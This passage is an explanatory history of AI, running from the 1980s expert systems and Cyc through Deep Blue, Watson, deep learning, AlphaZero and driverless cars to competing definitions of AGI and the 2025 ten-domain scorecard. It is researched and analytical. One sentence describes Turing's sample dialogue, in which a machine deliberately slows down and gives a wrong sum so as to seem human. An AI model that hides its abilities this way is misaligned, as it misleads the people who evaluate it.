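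Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million in 1981 for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. The project focused on machines that could carry out many logical inferences at once. It ended in June 1992 without reaching those goals. Faster inference would have helped anyone who already had the right rules, but it couldn't supply missing ones.

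The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the military research agency formerly called ARPA. The initiative had practical military goals, with general intelligence as a long-term objective, and by 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. In 1987 a new head of the office in charge dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts. DARPA never got the autonomous vehicle or the pilot's assistant it had wanted, but it did get DART, a planning program that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War and that reportedly saved enough money to repay everything DARPA had invested in AI.

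The boom also created a market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the preferred programming language of American AI researchers. The main specialist makers were Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. The market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could now run Lisp well for less money. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year, and most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Customers who moved working expert systems to cheaper computers also stopped buying Lisp machines, so the collapse does not by itself show that expert systems had failed, though it is often told as part of their failure.

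Enthusiasm for the programs lasted longer. A 1988 Los Angeles Times book review, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, still described AI as dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked, citing American Express as an example.

### Brittleness, and the attempt to cure it

Expert systems could be excellent on ordinary cases but make absurd mistakes on unusual ones, a weakness researchers called brittleness. For instance, none of the three rules about *Pseudomonas* requires the patient to be alive. If somebody enters the same answers about a corpse, the program still calculates 0.58 and may recommend an antibiotic. The certainty factor measures how strongly the rules support a conclusion, assuming that they apply, and the program has no way to check that assumption.

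MYCIN did generalise to some extent. Its rules could combine in ways nobody had listed beforehand, so it could give good advice about a patient unlike any its makers had seen, provided the rules covered everything important about the case. They could not cover a relevant fact that nobody had thought to include. An exam for doctors would not test whether they notice that a patient is dead, because any doctor who did as well as MYCIN on the ten meningitis cases would notice.

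Adding a rule about dead patients fixes only that one mistake. Almost every practical rule depends on an open-ended list of conditions, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. A rule that puts a circuit board in the next free slot, for example, assumes that the slot is undamaged, that the customer isn't keeping it for something else, and that the board won't block the air from a fan. A technician can deal with each problem when it comes up, but a program needs a rule for it in advance, and may need more rules for the exceptions to that rule.

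Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply the common sense that specialists leave unstated. His earlier programs for mathematical discovery had started well but stalled once they had used up their initial rules. He concluded that a program needed a large stock of everyday knowledge before it could keep learning. His team planned to enter millions of facts and rules by hand, after which Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and carry out its own scientific experiments. The planned knowledge base was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had considered hopeless in 1960.

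Cyc eventually contained about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years of work and cost $200 million, or just under seven dollars each. That price might have been reasonable for a machine with common sense, but nobody knew how many assertions such a machine would need. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would take over its own education, but it never did.

### Moravec's paradox

Writing rules also requires someone who can state them. In one of the meningitis cases, an important clue was purpura, a purple rash caused by bleeding under the skin. A specialist can explain what purpura implies about the infection, and a programmer can turn that explanation into a rule. Explaining how to recognise the rash is much harder. MYCIN never had to recognise it, because a person had looked at the patient and written "purpura" in the summary.

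In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people now see and move without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning, he thought, was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and felt difficult because people were still bad at it.

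If Moravec was right, the early forecasters were misled by their own sense of effort. They saw programs prove theorems, which educated people find hard, and assumed that seeing a cup on a table would be easy by comparison. But his paradox is less reliable as a rule for predicting what will be hard for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that it reflects which problems AI researchers think are worth working on. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and many are hard for both. If researchers pay attention only to the remaining tasks, human and machine difficulty will seem inversely related even if they aren't overall. The evidence of the 1980s also came mostly from hand-written programs, so it couldn't show how hard perception would be for a system that learned from examples. It is safer to conclude that human effort is a poor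 guide to machine difficulty, whether one expects the two to match or to be opposite.

### The warning of 1984 and the second winter

Some researchers saw that trouble might be coming. At the 1984 panel Drew McDermott, who in 1976 had complained about wishful names for programs, described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse as its "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would achieve little, the new companies would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

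Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and he expected their executives to lose patience and complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. He admitted that ten years earlier he had told a sceptical colleague he could solve certain problems in ten years. He hadn't solved them, and he now thought they might take more than fifty.

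John McDermott, XCON's creator, disagreed with both of them. He argued that customers with inflated expectations would become better informed, as long as a reasonable share of systems proved useful. When an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but said he didn't know how much money they were saving or how regularly companies used them. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably grow.

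Drew McDermott's scenario was fairly accurate, though the collapse took longer than five years and was less complete than he had imagined. Ohlander's forecast about funding had held for about three years when DARPA began its cuts in 1987. The Lisp machine market collapsed that same year, and the Fifth Generation project ended five years later. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

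### What survived

John McDermott was partly right, because companies kept using the technique where it suited them. Chandrasekaran had said in 1984 that it worked for problems that need a lot of knowledge but little problem-solving, and that a useful product might be "10% AI and 90% other". Configuring complicated equipment is one such problem, and in 1993 AT&T was using a configuration system that followed the approach XCON had pioneered. CLIPS, a tool for writing rule-based programs, ran on ordinary computers, and companies continued to use rule engines for business decisions. Many researchers also continued their work, but in the following years they often called it informatics, knowledge-based systems or machine learning, partly to avoid the reputation that "artificial intelligence" had acquired.

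## From 1997 to 2019: champion machines and self-driving cars

Chess programs kept improving through the second AI winter, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Over the next twenty years machines also beat the best players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and at Go, and neural networks learned to label photographs about as accurately as people. These successes led to confident forecasts about medicine and driving. Developers could reuse much more of some systems than of others for new tasks.

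### Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second, using 480 chips designed for the purpose. At the end of each line of play it scored the position with a weighted sum:

$$V(s)=\sum_i w_i f_i(s)$$

Each $f_i$ measures one feature of the position $s$, such as the number of extra pawns or whether a rook stands on a column with no pawns, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. The chips recognised about 8,000 features. IBM's engineers, with help from grandmasters, set most of the weights by hand.

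IBM gained little from this that it could use outside chess, apart from some experience of parallel computing. Brooks pointed out that the program couldn't even teach the game. A human player can explain why a certain type of move is usually good, but a program of this kind can only show that the move leads to positions where the opponent has worse options.

IBM's next champion, Watson, looked much more useful. Given a *Jeopardy!* clue, it identified the type of answer required, searched a large store of encyclopedias and news articles, and listed candidate answers. More than a hundred small scoring programs then checked each candidate for evidence, such as whether the dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed only if it was high enough. In February 2011 it finished with $77,147, against $24,000 and $21,600 for two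 of the show's greatest champions. It also answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", because it treated the category as only one of many pieces of evidence.

Doctors diagnose patients in roughly this way, by proposing candidates and weighing evidence, and IBM went on to apply Watson to cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a Watson project before putting it on hold in 2016. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained another version largely on hypothetical patients, so its advice mostly reproduced their preferences. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described some of the recommendations as unsafe. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

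Watson's overall design carried over to medicine, but the parts that had made it good at *Jeopardy!* did not. A clue has one short answer, usually the title of an encyclopedia article, and IBM had many thousands of old clues with known answers to train Watson on. A cancer patient has a thick file of inconsistent notes, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment even in hindsight.

### Networks that learned to see

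Backpropagation, which researchers worked out by the 1980s, provided what Rosenblatt's perceptron had lacked, a way to train many layers at once. It measures the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much each connection contributed, so that training can adjust them all. In practice it worked for only two or three layers at first, and people had to design the early processing of an image or a sound themselves. With more computing power, more data and some new techniques, deeper networks could learn those early steps too. Researchers called this approach deep learning, and Brooks credits much of the networks' improvement to their learning the early steps.

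In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the annual ImageNet contest with a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each entry could make five guesses per photograph, and theirs missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks missed it less than 5% of the time, about the error rate researchers had estimated for a person.

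A network like this outputs probabilities for its 1,000 labels and nothing else. Even at labelling, its accuracy was somewhat fragile. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III*, by Brooks, describes a vision system for cars that classified a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign after researchers stuck a few pieces of black and white tape on it. People notice at once that a stop sign is red, even in odd lighting, but nothing in the training had made the network rely on that. The researchers placed the tape deliberately to fool the system, so the example is evidence that it used different cues from people, but little evidence of how often it would misread an ordinary sign.

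### From Atari to AlphaZero

The London company DeepMind combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Its Atari player took in the pixels on the screen and learned a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, an estimate of the points still to come. After every move, training pushed this estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

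where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. If breaking a brick earns 1 point, the best continuation is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. By 2015 the same program, with the same settings, could reach at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, however, and the one that had learned *Pong* couldn't play *Breakout*.

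Go was harder than chess for older programs because a player has about 250 moves to choose from each turn, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring positions. For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one neural network on 30 million positions from human games to suggest promising moves, and another on games the program played against itself to estimate who was winning. A tree search then concentrated on the suggested moves. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

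AlphaZero followed in 2017. Given only the rules and no human games, it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero was a real advance in generality over Deep Blue, since nobody had to write 8,000 features for each game. But it used a separately trained network for each game.

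Brooks (2017) wrote that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not. In 2020 DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to explore nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling. AlphaZero learned to play them all very well, but DeepMind trained it from scratch for each version.

### *Breakout* with the paddle moved

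In *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A skilled player would barely notice if the paddle were a few pixels higher. Kansky, Silver and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian AI company, tested whether such a change would affect A3C, then a leading deep reinforcement learning method. Their paper, *Schema Networks* (2017), compared A3C with a method of their own.

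A3C learns which action to take for a given pattern of pixels. According to Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), it reached expert scores after training on 200,000 frames of the researchers' version of the standard game. The researchers then tested it on four altered versions without further training. One had the raised paddle, and another had a wall in the middle of the screen. In a third, the bricks formed a small target that jumped to a new place after every hit. The last had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air, losing points for each one dropped.

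The rival method, the Schema Network, takes in a list of objects and learns small rules of cause and effect. One rule might be that if the player presses "left" and the space to the left of the paddle is empty, the paddle moves left. A rule applies when all its conditions hold, and the network predicts an event if at least one rule for it applies. To choose an action, the program picks a reward it could reach and works backwards through the rules to find the moves that would produce it. Raising the paddle changes which moves are best, but the rules all remain true.

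The table gives average points per game, with the standard deviation after each.

| Version of the game | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Jumping target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Three balls | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

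With the raised paddle, A3C averaged less than one point, though the large standard deviation means that some games still went well. Giving it the objects' positions raised its average to 11.10, which suggests that missing information explains only part of the gap. In a further test, both methods trained on a version of the game in which hitting a brick gained or lost a point depending on the brick's colour. They then played a layout with all the point-gaining bricks on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.77, whereas A3C with object data favoured neither side and averaged 1.55.

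The comparison has weaknesses. Vicarious had an interest in the result, and the paper doesn't give A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of its drop is unknown. The Schema Network also depended on a tidy list of objects and the absence of randomness, and few real problems have either. The company's results for *Space Invaders*, which include the original game, are less dramatic. When the researchers raised the protective bunkers by 3%, A3C dropped from 44.2 points to 34.5 and the Schema Network from 46.5 to 45.4. In a version with a single alien, though, A3C scored 6.94, slightly below the 7.45 for random play.

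A3C had also seen only one layout during training, so relying on the exact height of the paddle didn't lower its score. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2018 that agents trained on more levels of a platform game did better on levels they had never seen, although they needed thousands of training levels to do well. The *Breakout* result is therefore good evidence that an expert score on one layout doesn't imply an understanding of the game, but it doesn't show that networks trained on pixels can never learn to understand it.

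### Brooks on performance and competence

In his 2017 essay, Brooks argued that people expected so much more from such systems because they inferred general competence from performance on a single task, a mistake he had warned about in 2015. When a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask them how to pay for the bus too. Brooks thought people wrongly extended the same trust to machines.

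This time his example was software that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who can give that label also knows the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far someone can throw it, and that a three-month-old baby can't play. The software of 2017 could only produce more labels. The example no longer describes the best systems, because present-day LLMs that accept images can easily answer questions about all of these things. His warning about the inference still holds, because nobody could have learned from the labels alone which later system would have the rest of the knowledge.

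People can also overestimate a program's general ability from its exam results. In 1961, a program by James Slagle outperformed MIT undergraduates at first-year calculus, but this brought machines no closer to passing the rest of the degree.

Brooks listed six other causes of bad forecasts. Words such as "learn" and "play" cover a much wider range of abilities in people than in a particular program. People imagine future technology as magic, with no limits that anyone could check, or picture it arriving in an otherwise unchanged world. They overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones. They also forget how slowly companies replace expensive equipment.

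The remaining cause is assuming that exponential growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The largest iPhone that year had 256, because people stopped wanting more once the device could hold all their music. But extrapolation can also be too cautious. Brooks notes that Gordon Moore had only four data points when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years, and the growth lasted for fifty.

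### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in late 2026.

The profession grew instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, up 55% since Hinton's forecast, even though it used AI widely. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

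Even in image analysis, networks that scored well at one hospital often did worse at another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals where they had been trained. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than another, a network could raise its score by using the source of an X-ray instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

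Better networks wouldn't have made Hinton's whole forecast right, however, because he had inferred the end of a job from progress on one of its tasks. Most products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that matters. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for their reports. And if software makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more scans.

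### Driverless cars and the long tail

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 km/h. By the mid-2010s, companies were promising cars that would not need a human driver. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to ensuring his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel in ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

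The main technical obstacle was what engineers call the long tail, the enormous number of situations that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will then meet some unusual event every 1,000 miles. If the events occur independently, the share of kinds that a fleet has never met after $m$ million miles is

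$$e^{-m/10}$$

After 10 million miles this is still 37%, and after 30 million it is 5%. In reality some kinds are far rarer than others, so the last few per cent take even longer. Brooks explains that chess doesn't have this problem, because no unexpected piece can appear on the board. On a road there may be a tornado or a sheet of styrofoam. Human drivers handle these using what they know about the rest of the world, but a system without that knowledge needs training for each one.

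The promises for 2020 came true only on a tiny scale, when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix that October. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and GM closed it down in December 2024. Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Teenagers can now ride alone in eight areas.

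Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm first, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, takes this as evidence of how much human help the service still needs. Waymo also paused its San Antonio service in 2026, partly to improve how its cars detect floodwater (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*, 2026).

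The most serious setback came that November. Three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco considers autonomous vehicles safer than human drivers overall but says they often can't understand context (WFTV, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*).

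The two views are compatible, because a car can have fewer crashes than people do in ordinary traffic and still make a mistake at roadworks that few people would make. Waymo's growth also shows that a company can run a large service before its cars can handle every rare situation, because it can choose the streets, keep people on call and withdraw from places where the cars do badly. The broader promise of a car that anyone can buy and that will drive itself anywhere has not been met.

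### A method can generalise when a trained system does not

Deep learning as a method spread remarkably far in these years, although the abilities of individual systems seemed to carry over to almost nothing else. Around 2012 it became the dominant method in speech recognition, where the input is a sound wave instead of a grid of pixels. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in the main international contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, and by 2020 its successor was close to laboratory accuracy for many of them.

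Bar-Hillel had used translation as his example of a problem that needed a universal encyclopedia. Brooks notes that by 2018 both Google and Bing could correctly translate "The telephone is working. The electrician is working." into German, which needs a different verb for each sentence. They did this without a hand-written rule about electricians, so they had acquired some of the knowledge Bar-Hillel thought necessary in a way he hadn't considered. They still failed on longer passages where the meaning depended on several sentences of context.

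Researchers in all these fields could reuse backpropagation, the same kinds of processor and many of the same network designs, but they couldn't simply reuse a network trained for another field. They also needed either a large collection of examples or a simulator in which a program could practise. AlphaFold depended on a public database of protein structures that biologists had spent decades building. In the 1980s MYCIN's inference engine had also worked for new subjects, but specialists had to state the rules for each one. Deep learning spread much further because it replaced most of the work of stating rules with collecting data.

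So a sceptic could be right about AlphaGo's limits and still be badly wrong about deep learning. AlphaGo couldn't play chess, but that was a limit of one trained network, and AlphaZero learned chess the following year. Equally, the method's success in a new field didn't make any existing network more general.

The division wasn't absolute even then. In 2017 researchers at Stanford took a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and trained it further on about 129,000 images of skin disease. The network then matched 21 dermatologists at distinguishing cancers from harmless growths in photographs. The layers that had learned to detect edges and textures in pictures of dogs and cars were also useful for skin, but the network couldn't diagnose anything until it had trained on the skin images.

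## What counts as general intelligence: definitions from 1950 to 2026

Whether an LLM that can draft a contract and debug a program counts as a general intelligence depends on the definition used, while AlphaGo didn't qualify under any definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds no agreed definition, partly because many of the proposed ones come from companies describing their own products. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) also finds no generally accepted test.

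### Turing's imitation game (1950)

Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He set no formal pass mark, but people often treat this prediction as one, so that a machine passes if it fools at least 30% of interrogators.

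LLMs have met that standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a five-minute version of the test in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. But interrogators in the same experiment also took ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, for the human 23% of the time, so the 30% mark isn't very demanding.

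The game tests only abilities that show up in typed conversation and that interrogators think to ask about. A machine can also do better by hiding its strengths. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the machine waits 30 seconds when asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, then gives an answer that is wrong by 100. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI, and proposes a new version in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

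### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence (2007)

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention people at all. They condensed about 70 existing definitions into one, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

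Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, from noughts and crosses to a whole economy. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of about 1/1,000 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the total, but there are so many complicated ones that an agent must also do well in those to get a very high score.

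Nobody can calculate this number, partly because the list of environments is infinite and partly because no program can compute $K$ in general. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few hundred extra bits, it could go through environments one by one until it found the first with $K$ above a million, and then simulate it. The extended program would then describe that environment in under 11,000 bits, even though the shortest description is supposed to take more than a million. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length.

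The definition also doesn't set a score above which an agent counts as generally intelligent; it only ranks agents. It doesn't limit computing time, so an agent that took a thousand years over each move could rank highest. Researchers have built practical tests on the same idea, using a finite sample of computer-generated environments, but the results depend on which environments are in the sample.

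### Most economically valuable work (2018)

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* This is closer to what most people want to know, but "most" is ambiguous. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of a country's 100 occupations, and those 60 account for 40% of all wages. The system would meet the definition if work is measured by number of occupations, but not if it is measured by wages.

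Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" preferred by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would use the term "transformative AI" once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This threshold specifies what "most" means, but it isn't the definition in the charter.

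It is also unclear which humans the system has to beat. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average one, or one picked at random. The set of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. People once earned a living doing arithmetic. A pocket calculator outperforms them all, but that doesn't count today because nobody pays for the work any more.

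The charter's definition doesn't require any ability to generalise. A thousand separate programs, each trained on one occupation, would arguably satisfy it. Google DeepMind's version, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", drops the economic condition and leaves out physical work, but "most" is just as vague.

OpenAI has also used other standards. According to leaked documents, it tied AGI to $100 billion in profits for the purposes of its contract with Microsoft. A company could make that much from a narrow product, or make less from a general one if competitors undercut its price. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold gives both companies financial reasons to delay declaring AGI or to keep the definition vague. In 2024 OpenAI also produced a five-level scale of progress that ends with AI able to do the work of an organisation, but Fortune (2024) noted that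 none of the levels was labelled AGI. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that year that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency (2019)

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some of its weights, his formula is roughly

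$$I \approx \underset{T}{\text{average}}\ \frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}$$

For each task $T$, $GD_T$ (generalisation difficulty) measures how far the test situations differ from those the system has met. $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system's makers built in, and $E_T$ is the experience the system needed. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A stored table of three-digit products scores zero, however accurate it is, because it never handles anything new.

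Chollet's is the only major definition based entirely on generalisation. To apply it, he published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer a new rule from a few examples. But he gave no pass mark for AGI. His definition also depends on how much prior knowledge and experience a system has had, which is very hard to estimate for an LLM whose training data are mostly secret.

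His measure also leaves out how useful a system is. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on two versions of ARC with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that people often didn't prefer the models with higher ARC scores. Chollet was trying to separate intelligence from accumulated skill, so this isn't really an objection to his measure, but an employer and a cognitive scientist could reasonably want different definitions.

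### The Levels of AGI grid (2023)

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, gave up on a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (2023) proposes rating performance and generality separately, with autonomy as a further question. The grid has two columns, for narrow systems and general ones, and six rows. Below "No AI" at the bottom nothing counts, and the rows above it compare a system with people:

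- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: better than 99%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

AlphaGo was a narrow system at the "virtuoso" level, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was a general system at only the "emerging" level. A yes-or-no definition of AGI can't separate breadth from level of performance. "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people mean by AGI. It requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

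The paper left the choice of test tasks to later work. This is a serious gap, because a model could be expert at programming, competent at law and very poor at remembering a conversation from last week. Its level in the general column would then depend on how many tasks of each kind the test included.

### The ten-domain scorecard (2025)

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies such a list. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, helped write it. The paper defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades from the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. The theory places a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as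 reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

The scorecard has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and AGI means scoring all 100. Each domain is divided into smaller tests. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-4 scored 0 in this domain, while GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

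| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2), adaptation (1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images and video (3), sound (2), combining the two (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up answers (4), fluency (2) |
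| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm, music (1 each) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Timed tasks (7) |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5's only zero was in storing new memories. The test items include recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day and the plot of a film from last weekend. Both models also lost all 4 points available for avoiding made-up answers. One item in that part of the test asks for Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened.

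Twelve of the 30 points that separate the models come from images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 tested couldn't process. Another 13 come from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

The 57% total adds up scores for unlike abilities, so it doesn't mean "more than halfway to AGI". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. A model that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would still get 90%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them, on the grounds that each ability is essential, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, but the weights, the rule for combining the scores and the treatment of memory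 were all free choices.

The treatment of memory matters most for current systems. An agent whose harness saves notes in a file can recall yesterday's shopping list, although its parameters haven't changed. Reynolds considers such methods a way to "fake persistence". But people use notebooks too, and someone who only cares whether the agent remembers the list has no reason to mind how. Up to 10 points depend on whether such notes count as memory.

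Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the scorecard still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also relies on the 2025 figures. That paper notes that the scorecard omits six physical or sensory abilities from the standard psychological list, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. They also excluded specialised job skills, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could do most paid work.

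### The general factor in people and in models

The idea of a general ability, which sits at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate. Psychologists summarise these correlations with the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. They call this sum, the first principal component, the general factor, or *g*. It typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation.

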